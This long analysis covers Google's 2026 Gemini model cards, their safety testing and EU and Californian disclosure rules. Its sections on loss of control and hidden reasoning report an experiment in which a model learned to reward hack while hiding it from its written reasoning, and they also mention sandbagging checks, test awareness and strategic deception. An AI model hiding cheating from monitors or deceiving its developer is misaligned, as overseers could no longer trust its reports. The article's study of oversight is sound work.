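The 3.6 Flash card includes benchmark scores for the new model and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can compare them with Google's claim.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE (long software engineering tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
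| SWE-Bench Pro (varied coding tasks) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (coding through a command line) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the card, yet Google described 3.1 Pro there as its "most generally capable model". Both can be true, because Google chose benchmarks that suit a model for coding and office work. *Model Drop* reports that 3.5 Flash did worse than 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The 3.6 Flash card includes neither test. Epoch AI also puts 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of 3.5 Flash overall, by 156 to 155.

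But Google's claim covered the framework's domains, which include machine learning research. MLE-Bench is the closest thing in the card to a test of that domain. A score 50% higher than the older model's looks like a material increase, and Google did not explain why it was not one.

The relevant gap between the two models could be smaller than 21 points, because Google tested 3.1 Pro for severe risks mainly in Deep Think mode, which may be better at machine learning tasks than the version in the benchmark table. MLE-Bench also tests only the ability to build a good model for a defined problem, which is one part of the research work that the critical level for automation covers. The score therefore does not show that 3.6 Flash was near that level, or even that it had crossed the alert threshold.

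The DeepSWE scores are harder to interpret. The jump from 12% to 49% is the largest in the table, but the models are less than five points apart on the other two coding benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had a particular difficulty with very long tasks, which the newer models overcame. That would still matter for safety, since a model would need to complete long tasks to carry out a cyberattack or a research project by itself. However, software engineering is not one of the framework's domains, and Google ran separate cyber tests.

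The following month, Google fully tested 3.7 Flash, which scored even higher than 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE, and found it below the alert thresholds for AI research. If that finding is right, 3.6 Flash was almost certainly below them too. Google therefore seems to have been right that 3.6 Flash had not reached the critical levels for AI research, but its stated reason was doubtful.

Google also did not need to make such a strong claim, because its current framework allows material gains without a new assessment if the case for accepting the risk still holds. It could have acknowledged that 3.6 Flash was much better at machine learning engineering and explained why this left enough of a margin, though it would have had to publish the margin to make that explanation convincing.

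### The fresh evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash 23 days after 3.6 Flash, and this time it ran the full set of severe-risk tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives no reason. Google may have detected a jump in capability, or the regular interval between tests may have ended. The tests came 175 days after the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the EU code generally requires an updated Model Report after six months, slightly longer than that.

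This was the first of the six cards to give verdicts on tracked levels. Google found that the model had reached no tracked or critical levels, but had crossed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The last Gemini model to cross the CBRN threshold had been Deep Think in August 2025.

Google based its CBRN assessment on tests in which experts tried to get the model to help with an attack. It reported a "modest" advantage over what people could find on the web. Some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of an attack in both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

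The need for steering is a good reason, because the critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask for or recognise a wrong answer. The average is less persuasive, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a low average can hide a few complete successes. Google did not report in the card how many experts took part, how many succeeded completely, or what skills they had. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether success required rare expertise or just persistence.

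According to Google's table, the model is close enough to the critical level to set off a warning but has not reached the tracked level, which is meant to be easier to reach. Google ruled out the tracked level because the model lacked the "actionable depth" needed to complete the most important attack paths. Yet in the next row, Google reported that some experts had obtained actionable information for an entire attack. It may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or meant that the model lacked this depth without an expert's guidance.

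Google gave even less detail for its other verdicts. For AI research, it wrote that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. It gave no RE-Bench score to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27, and no odds ratio for manipulation. It also wrote that 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions. Google had checked whether Gemini 3 Pro deliberately underperformed in tests, but the 3.7 Flash card does not mention such a check.

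### What the new tests imply about Gemini 3.6 Flash

Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, so its CBRN result is also relevant to the earlier release. In July, Google had relied on a February finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold. By 13 August, a Gemini model was above it. 3.7 Flash may have been the first to cross the threshold, but 3.6 Flash or 3.5 Flash could have crossed it earlier, and Google reported no new CBRN tests on either.

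The benchmarks in the August card do not show whether 3.6 Flash was far below the threshold. On LABBench2, a set of realistic biology research tasks, the score rose from 76.1% for 3.6 Flash to 82.1% for 3.7 Flash. The gain is clear, but not large enough to imply that 3.6 Flash was far below the threshold.

The safety buffer worked in the sense that Google's next full evaluation detected the change before any model had reached the critical level. But crossing an alert threshold is also supposed to prompt a response plan, which Google cannot begin until it knows a model has crossed the threshold. Google did strengthen its CBRN and cyber safeguards against jailbreaks for 3.6 Flash, so users were not relying on the February test results alone. It updated those safeguards again for the August release, according to its *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

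### The 3.7 framework report and undated edits to the cards

On release day, Google wrote at the end of the 3.7 Flash card that a framework report would follow "shortly". By September, the later version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) had a link to the report in place of that sentence. It was the first framework report for a Gemini 3 update and came nine months after the one for Gemini 3 Pro. This time Google published the verdicts on release day without the report, even though the model had crossed one more alert threshold than Gemini 3 Pro.

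Google made other changes to the card between the two versions. It added "support for agentic video understanding" to the description and complex video reasoning to the list of uses. The severe-risk table and the benchmark scores stayed the same. Both versions are labelled "Published: August 2026", and neither has a list of changes. A reader who opened the card in September could not tell that the framework report had been missing at launch, or that Google had since expanded the model's description.

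The Gemini 3.1 Pro card changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version from June, adds Gemini Enterprise to the list of products that offer the model and removes the heading that dated the severe-risk results to February 2026. The results and the card's publication date did not change.

These edits are minor, and updating a card is better than leaving it out of date. But the same practice would also hide a more important edit. Anyone checking whether Google published a safety result by release day has to rely on copies that other people happened to save. A dated list of changes at the end of each card would fix this.

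### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two thresholds already crossed

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, released 20 days after 3.7 Flash, Google went back to relying on an earlier model's results. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) states that the new model was not materially more capable in the framework's domains, so the 3.7 Flash results gave Google confidence that the new model was unlikely to have reached any tracked or critical level.

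Comparing 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, from only 20 days earlier, is more plausible than comparing 3.6 Flash with a model from five months earlier. But 3.7 Flash had crossed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, so the safety buffer did not cover its successor in either domain. Google had dealt with this in the 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash cards by reporting extra cyber tests. The 3.8 Flash card mentions no extra tests for either risk. Google refers to "our assessments", which may have included some, but does not say what they were.

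On the same day, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Constantin reports that only trusted testers and governments can use it. The 3.8 Flash card does not cover this version, even though its cyber skills set it apart. Restricting access is a substantial safeguard, and publishing detailed results could help attackers, but Google could still have published its overall verdict.

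The everyday safety results show another weakness of comparing each model only with the one before. Google reported that 3.8 Flash's rate of content rule violations in tests across several languages was 5.4 percentage points higher than 3.7 Flash's, and called this a slight regression. In July it had reported an improvement of 5.45 points on the same measure for 3.6 Flash. The two changes may roughly cancel out, but results from different cards are not directly comparable. The size of the problem is also unclear without absolute rates. A rise of 5.4 points could take the violation rate from 1% to 6.4%, which would be a serious decline, or from 40% to 45.4%, which would mean that 3.7 Flash was already failing often.

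## October and November 2026: the Gemini 4 Argon safety report

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in its Gemini 4 series, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a post by Google's chief AI architect, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". A select group of cyber defenders got it first. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026). The safety report released with this wider rollout is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 pages for Gemini 3 Pro's.

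### Thirteen days of restricted access

The defenders received a less restricted model than the public later did. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google gave them the model without cyber guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with hacking. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they got access through Google's Fairwind Program, and that Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

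Google probably published its safety documents on the day of the wider release. Google DeepMind's index dates the model card 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes Google's approach to the model's safety, came out the same day. The safety report is dated only by month. The index does not separate new cards from updated ones, so Google may have posted an earlier version of the card. If it did not, the defenders had the model for up to 13 days before the public could read about its risks. The exact gap is unclear because "rolling out soon" leaves open when the first defender got access.

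Google's framework usually requires a severe-risk assessment before release, so Google should have had at least its cyber results by the time the first defender used the model. The framework exempts low-risk deployments, and Google could argue that vetting the defenders made this one low-risk. But the exemption fits poorly, because Google had removed the safeguards in the one domain where every leading Gemini model since 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold.

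This was still a much smaller lapse than the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no card for 22 days. Most of Argon's users could read the documents on the day they got the model.

### The gap under Californian and EU law

SB 53 exempts access mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and the EU duties begin only when Google supplies the model on the EU market. Both deadlines therefore depend on who the defenders were and what they did with Argon.

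| Document | Reading that favours Google | Reading that does not |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | The defenders were mainly evaluating the model, so the report was due on 13 October | The defenders were using the model for their own work, so the report was due when the first of them got access |
| EU Model Report, sent to the AI Office | No defender in the EU had access, so the report was due on 13 October | Defenders in the EU had access, so the report was due when the first of them got it, unless the AI Office accepted a delay |
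| EU summary of training content, which Google must publish | Due on 13 October, for the same reason | Due when the first EU defender got access |

The stricter reading is more convincing for California. Google had named cyber defence as one of the model's purposes, so a defender who used Argon to find and fix flaws was using it as Google intended. Feedback from these users may have helped Google prepare the wider release, but that would not make evaluation the main purpose. This conclusion could change if the Fairwind Program's terms required participants mainly to test the model and report on it.

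On the stricter reading, Google missed the Californian deadline unless it had published the required information elsewhere by then. An earlier web page with summaries of the risk assessments would have been enough, because the law does not require a document called a transparency report. The duty also applies only if training Argon took more than 10²⁶ operations. It very likely did, but calling Argon a "frontier model" in an announcement does not establish that it meets the legal definition.

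Google has more time under the EU rules. If a defender in the EU got access on Wednesday 30 September, the full Model Report would have been due on 21 October, eight days after the wider release, with the 15-business-day delay that the code allows. The delay would not have applied to the risk assessment itself or the public summary of training content.

### How the report compares with the one for Gemini 3 Pro

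Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves as a framework report. In addition to the framework's capability tests, it has separate chapters on how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave.

| Part of the Argon report | First page | Difference from the Gemini 3 Pro report |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in training and use, account enforcement and trusted access | 8 | The earlier report listed possible protections and did not mention account monitoring |
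| CBRN weapons | 21 | Adds an assessment against the tracked capability level |
| Cyberattacks | 33 | Covers a domain the earlier report also covered |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | Covers a domain the earlier report also covered |
| Tests of the misuse safeguards | 55 | The earlier report gave no results from attempts to break them |
| Capability levels for loss of control | 63 | Adds an assessment against the tracked capability level |
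| Risks from automating AI research | 74 | The earlier report relied on a small set of research tasks |
| Overall risk of losing control | 79 | New |
| Alignment assessment | 90 | New |

The report also has a section on AI control, the practice of monitoring AI systems and preventing them from taking harmful actions.

The report's title and chapter order closely follow the EU code. Google organised the report around the four risks that signatories must assess, and used the code's name for the last, loss of control. Google DeepMind calls that domain "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" in its own framework. Google may have adapted the public report from the one it sent to the AI Office, though the shared headings do not prove it.

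### CBRN weapons and cyberattacks

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the last model before Argon for which Google had reported a full set of severe-risk tests, and it had crossed the alert thresholds in both domains. Google therefore could not rely on the safety buffer for a stronger model and had to test it directly.

In the CBRN chapter, Google spends about five pages on the critical level, then covers the tracked level, additional "static" evaluations and tests by outsiders. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which the 3.7 Flash card did not cover. This question matters a great deal for CBRN weapons because Google's verdict on 3.7 Flash depended on the model's answers lacking detail, and a model that was holding back would also leave out detail.

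The cyber chapter is seven pages long, compared with twelve for CBRN weapons and fifteen for manipulation, and about two of the seven assess the critical level. Length is a crude measure, and Google has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers. But readers most need to follow the reasoning on cyberattacks, because Google was promoting the model's strength in that domain and had released it without guardrails there. A vulnerability in hospital software is also different evidence from a score on Google's hacking exercises, because it is a flaw in a real product that people depend on. Finding one shows a skill that attackers need, though not that the model could carry out an attack.

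Google's conclusions on the two domains are on pages 31 and 39. Google could have gone ahead with a model even at a critical level if it had a safety case for its safeguards, so the chapter on safeguards matters whatever those conclusions are.

### Tests of the safeguards

Google gives Argon's safeguards an eight-page chapter, with two kinds of test.

Google ran coverage tests, which measure how much dangerous material the safeguards catch, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For robustness tests, which concern jailbreaks, the report has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm, but no separate section on radiological or nuclear weapons.

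Both kinds are necessary. Suppose a filter catches 99 of 100 dangerous requests in plain language, but one widely shared jailbreak defeats it every time. Its coverage would look excellent, but it would barely slow an attacker who knew the jailbreak. Google also rates how severe a jailbreak is, which is useful because a jailbreak that extracts one harmless sentence matters less than one that gets the model to answer freely on the whole subject.

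The chapter does not mean that Argon reached a critical level, since Google had kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro purely as a precaution.

The cyber results also do not apply to the version without cyber guardrails that Google gave to defenders. The main protection for that version was Google's control over who could use it and for what. Google's section on the Fairwind Program starts on page 11 and is at most two pages long.

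### Automation of AI research

Google stated its two main findings on AI research in the report's headings. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and it found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

These findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a project may do little for the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73 days. But if AI makes 90 days of the work that much faster, the project takes 19 days. A company's projects could therefore speed up only a little for a long time, and then a great deal once AI could handle most of the remaining steps.

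This assessment of the whole research process is better evidence than the five short research tasks Google relied on for Gemini 3 Pro, because the critical level for acceleration concerns the actual pace of AI progress. The first finding still depends on what Google counts as "significant". The second finding concerns the critical level for automation, which a model cannot reach while research teams need people for part of their work.

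### Loss of control and the alignment assessment

The Gemini 3 Pro report included what Google DeepMind called an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This approach mostly concerned the model's ability to undermine human control.

For Argon, Google repeated that kind of assessment and added an alignment assessment, which examines how the model behaves. It covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designer did not intend, and overreach means going beyond what the user authorised. The new assessment addresses a weakness in the earlier report, where Google had answered evidence of strategic deception mainly by pointing out that the model was bad at stealth. That answer becomes less reassuring as models improve, so Google also needs to know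 how often they attempt to deceive.

Google also gives an eleven-page assessment of the overall risk of losing control, with about three pages on its assumptions. Critics can use these to identify what would have to change for the conclusion to fail. The EU code requires Model Reports to include much the same information.

### An experiment on hidden reasoning

One of the report's most informative results concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers can read this text to catch a model cheating, but only if it accurately describes what the model is doing. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

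Google looked for this effect in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quoted the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, at least four days after the report came out. The results concern reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly.

| Measure | Change during training |
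|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% relative to the start |
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% relative to the start |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A person reading the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The model showed more signs of cheating but wrote about it less. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline.

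The comparison makes that explanation fairly convincing, although one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google had said that it mostly did not reward or penalise the content of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Given the new figures, the exceptions could matter, so readers have reason to want more detail about Google's training.

Cheng also pointed to results from CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model. Google could not have included the score in the original card because the benchmark did not exist when it released the model in February. A model with this ability could more easily hide its intentions from anyone monitoring its reasoning, though the score does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so.

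### No cards in the index for Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Fifteen days after Argon's wider release, Google announced Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Like Argon, it went first to cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Eight days later, Google introduced Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, described as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

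On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards listed neither of them.

| Model | Announced | Wider release | Card in the index on 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Yes, dated 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | No, 13 days after wider release |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 18 November | No, 5 days after release |

Google may have published cards without adding them to the index. But the index had an entry dated 5 November for another model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so Google had updated the index since announcing Carbon. For Argon and the last two Flash models, the dates in the index match their public release dates.

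Google did publish some test results for Carbon in its announcement. TrustList reports a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark that Google ran with the model's guardrails off. It also reports that no attacks succeeded in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The second result is relevant to safety, but neither shows whether Carbon reached a critical level. TrustList adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, which could give officials information that the public lacks.

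Carbon's missing card raises a harder question under SB 53 than Argon's 13-day gap. From 10 November, Google could no longer say that only a restricted group was evaluating the model. If Carbon is a new or substantially modified frontier model, Google should have published the required information by that date at the latest. Unless it did so in another document, its best remaining defence would be that Carbon is an update to Argon too small to count as a substantial modification under Google's own criteria. That defence would be hard to reconcile with Google's description of Carbon as "our next frontier model".

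The lack of a public card would not in itself break EU rules, because the Model Report goes to the AI Office. But Google would struggle to treat Carbon as similarly safe to Argon on cyberattack risk, given how it advertised the new model, so it would need independent outside tests in that domain before release unless another exception applied.

Neon's position is less clear. Google may have judged that Neon, a cheaper model, was no more capable than Argon or Carbon in the framework's domains, as it had judged for several Flash models. Google made that argument in a few sentences of the Gemini 3.8 Flash card on release day, so it had little reason to take longer for Neon.

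## What regulators see and what the public sees

Gemini 4 Carbon had no model card in Google DeepMind's public index in late November 2026, but the EU's AI Office may already have had a long report on it. If Google followed the EU code, EU officials could read the company's test results, its reasons for releasing the model and its plans for the next six months. California officials would have received much less, because SB 53 makes companies publish most of the required information instead of sending it to the state.

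| Item | AI Office | California | Companies that build on Gemini | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | In full | Nothing | Nothing | A summary, in some cases |
| Model documentation under the AI Act | On request | Nothing | The parts meant for them | Whatever Google chooses to publish |
| Frontier Safety Framework | In full | Published version | Published version | Published version |
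| Training summary, California transparency report, Google's framework reports | Published version | Published version | Published version | Published version |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No separate duty | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reports of serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | Nothing | Anonymised Californian report each year from 2027 |

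California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to disasters. The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 but receives no regular documents from Google. Employees who manage the most serious safety risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and the law bars their employer from retaliating.

Companies that build products on Gemini can get more information about the model than the public can. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), Google must publish contact details for requesting information. If a company needs more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, Google normally has 14 days to provide it but may protect its trade secrets. The information comes with confidentiality conditions, so a company that learns of a serious weakness this way may not be free to tell anyone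 else, although it can complain to the Commission.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Google must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. Samwald and colleagues note in the code that the AI Office keeps the report confidential under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which obliges the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations.

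Article 78 restricts what officials can do with the report, but it does not stop Google from publishing it. The code lists a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver a Model Report. Google might have to remove material that belongs to others, such as a tester's confidential findings, but it keeps the rest secret by choice.

The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Under rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the AI Office can give the panel access to company documents that the Commission has requested on the panel's behalf. The Commission can also appoint experts to test a model. These experts can check Google's work, but they have to keep what they learn confidential.

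Companies must defend their confidentiality claims more fully when the Commission gathers documents for proceedings that could end in a fine. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim and supply a version of the documents without the confidential information. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. Ordinary Model Reports are not subject to this process.

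### When the public gets a summary

A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is "necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it need not publish one for a similarly safe model. The summary must outline the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

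Google and its critics could disagree about when a public summary is "necessary". Google could argue that the public rarely needs one because the AI Office already has the full report. A critic could reply that a summary of a leading model's report is almost always necessary, because outside researchers find errors that officials miss. The code partly supports the critic, because signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But the company decides first, and outsiders cannot easily challenge its decision without seeing the report.

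Google's long public safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers both risks and safeguards, so it probably exceeds what the code requires of a summary. Some Flash models have cards with only a few sentences on severe risks. Those cards may meet the requirement if Google treated the models as similarly safe, but readers cannot tell from the cards whether it did.

### Can the public request the full report?

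EU citizens and anyone living in the EU can request documents held by the European Commission, including its AI Office, under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Mateus Carvalho, for example, used the law to ask the AI Office which civil society groups had helped draft the code of practice.

A request for a Gemini Model Report would be much harder to win. The regulation requires the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation. The last two exceptions do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission must also consider releasing the parts of a document that no exception covers.

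The most likely result is therefore a refusal or a heavily redacted copy. A narrow request might still succeed, such as one for only the date Google delivered a report. That date would show whether Google met the deadline and reveal little about its technology.

### What SB 53 lets a developer redact

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It does not have to send the unredacted information to the state, but the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

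The duty to explain redactions is easier to meet because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. Suppose a model solves 9 of 12 hacking exercises and Google does not want to publish the score. Google would have to explain blacking out the number, but if it wrote only that the model stayed below the critical capability level, it would arguably have summarised the result without redacting anything, and so would not have to explain the omission.

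The main limit on such omissions is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that left out a result that contradicted its conclusion could break that ban. However, the ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a vague summary with a defensible conclusion would probably be lawful.

### Risks from models used inside the company

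A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help develop its successor. Outsiders cannot misuse the model during that time unless they steal it, but the model could still damage the company's systems or escape its control. Google DeepMind counts some internal uses as high-risk, including building security infrastructure and automating AI research.

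SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. If Google began using a very large model internally in January and released it in June, the office might receive a summary by April, but the public would get its first document in June.

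The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 also exempts them from the California Public Records Act, under which people can ordinarily request state documents. The same exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and employees' reports of dangers or violations.

The summaries of internal risks are the least visible of these three. The attorney general and the office can pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 they must publish anonymised information about those reports every year. SB 53 provides for neither step with the summaries, so the public will not learn even how many were submitted from the annual reports. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not explicitly require it to review the summaries, or give it power to demand the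 full assessments.

If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls outside a test, and this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. If that happened at Google, the state would normally know within 15 days, but the public might read only an anonymised entry months later.

### Where an outside tester's findings disappear

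Suppose a security firm spends three weeks testing a new Gemini model and gives Google a 40-page report. The report includes the logs of two simulated attacks that nearly succeeded, and the firm's opinion that Google's safeguards are too weak.

1. **Google** has the whole report. Its contract with the firm determines whether the firm can publish anything itself.
2. **The AI Office** should receive the report with the Model Report if it is "available" and existing confidentiality obligations allow it. If those obligations keep the firm's report out, Google must still supply all the test results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The Commission can also ask for anything else it needs to check compliance, according to the text of the Act's Article 91 on Better Regulation, a legal information site.
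3. **California** receives no copy. Google must publish the extent to which outside testers took part, and a summary of the results of its own risk assessments. It can therefore disclose that an outside firm tested the model for cyber risks without including the firm's opinion of the safeguards, unless leaving it out would make the document misleading.
4. **Companies that build on the model** might learn of a weakness that affects their products, but Google has no general duty to send them the report.
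5. **The public** gets Google's account of the findings, plus whatever the firm can publish.

The public loses the detail when Google condenses the 40 pages into a few lines. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, for example, Google mentioned strategic deception "in certain limited circumstances" but did not describe those circumstances. The AI Office may have seen them, but it could not simply have published them.

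Under the code, testers count as independent only if they are free from the company's control when they reach their conclusions. The code also says that sharing their reports with the AI Office should leave them in control of publishing their findings. But it does not override a confidentiality agreement a tester has already signed, so a firm could criticise Google in its report but be unable to repeat the criticism in public.

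### Penalties

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could face a fine of up to $3 billion, 3,000 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing it access to a model.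 Because the code is voluntary, the Commission could fine a company for a late or incomplete Model Report only by showing that it breached the Act itself.

Losing access to the EU market might be worse for Google than a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the European Commission can take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of a breach.

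### Enforcement so far

Google's published safety documents and the press coverage of its Gemini launches mention no request, inquiry or penalty from the AI Office or California over the company's documentation. Those sources are mostly about the models, so they don't rule out action by either regulator. The EU's powers were also only four months old in early December 2026.

Much enforcement happens in private. The AI Office can start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and the Commission can request documents or test a model without first opening formal proceedings. California's attorney general could also write to Google without announcing it. A lawsuit would normally become public, but an inquiry that ended with a corrected document might not. The public also cannot tell whether the AI Office let Google deliver the Argon Model Report late.

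A lack of public action would therefore not show that Google's documents complied with the law, or that regulators had ignored them. The Commission has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### The case for confidentiality

Some parts of a Model Report are unsuitable for publication. Sample outputs from a biological weapons test, for example, could contain the instructions that Google's safeguards are meant to block. A description of where the safeguards fail would also help attackers.

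Trade secrets are a separate concern, because Google's plans for developing its models would interest its rivals. A submission in the German parliament's public lobby register objected even to how much detail a draft of the code would require companies to document about parameters, data and computing power, warning that this could expose trade secrets and hazardous information.

Companies can easily apply this argument too broadly. According to an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) about other parts of the AI Act, companies can obstruct transparency by claiming that basic features of a system are proprietary. Publishing the names of outside testers and the dates of tests is unlikely to give a rival much of an advantage.

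Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. If a company had to publish the conditions under which its case for releasing a model would fail, its lawyers might reduce them to a few harmless generalities. This is a strong argument for keeping some of the reasoning private, but it applies less to test scores, which the company must report to the AI Office in full anyway. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives another reason for confidentiality, to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

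### The case for publication

Regulators have few people to read the reports. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In a July 2025 statement published alongside the European Commission's text, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in that unit and 200 in the whole team applying the Act. They assumed the strictest rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

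Even that could mean a heavy workload. If ten companies each submitted six new or updated Model Reports a year, the safety unit would receive more than one a week, each with detailed results in at least four risk areas. Its staff also have to deal with incidents, safety frameworks and possible violations. Officials could easily miss an error that a specialist in virology or network security would spot.

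Outside readers can add to that expertise. They can compare one company's methods with another's, try to reproduce a result on the released model, and point out conclusions that do not follow from the evidence. They also do not need to maintain a working relationship with Google. In SB 53, California's lawmakers wrote that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", but they also cited public safety to justify keeping incident reports secret.

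Published safety documents cannot replace inspection by regulators. Under the implementing act, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors did. Outsiders who have only the public version of Gemini cannot run the same tests.

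The arguments for secrecy are strongest for dangerous transcripts, weaknesses in safeguards and future plans, but they do not justify withholding basic facts about the process. The AI Office could publish the date it received each Model Report, whether it allowed a delay, and whether the company treated the model as similarly safe to an earlier one. Google could publish the same facts, and could let its testers say publicly whether its summary of their findings was fair.

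## Comparing completeness and timing across releases, and what explains the change

Outsiders cannot read the Model Reports Google sends to the AI Office, so they have to judge its progress from what it publishes. The table below covers ten main releases, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. It shows how long people outside Google had each model before the first safety document appeared, and whether Google's safety documents contained seven things:

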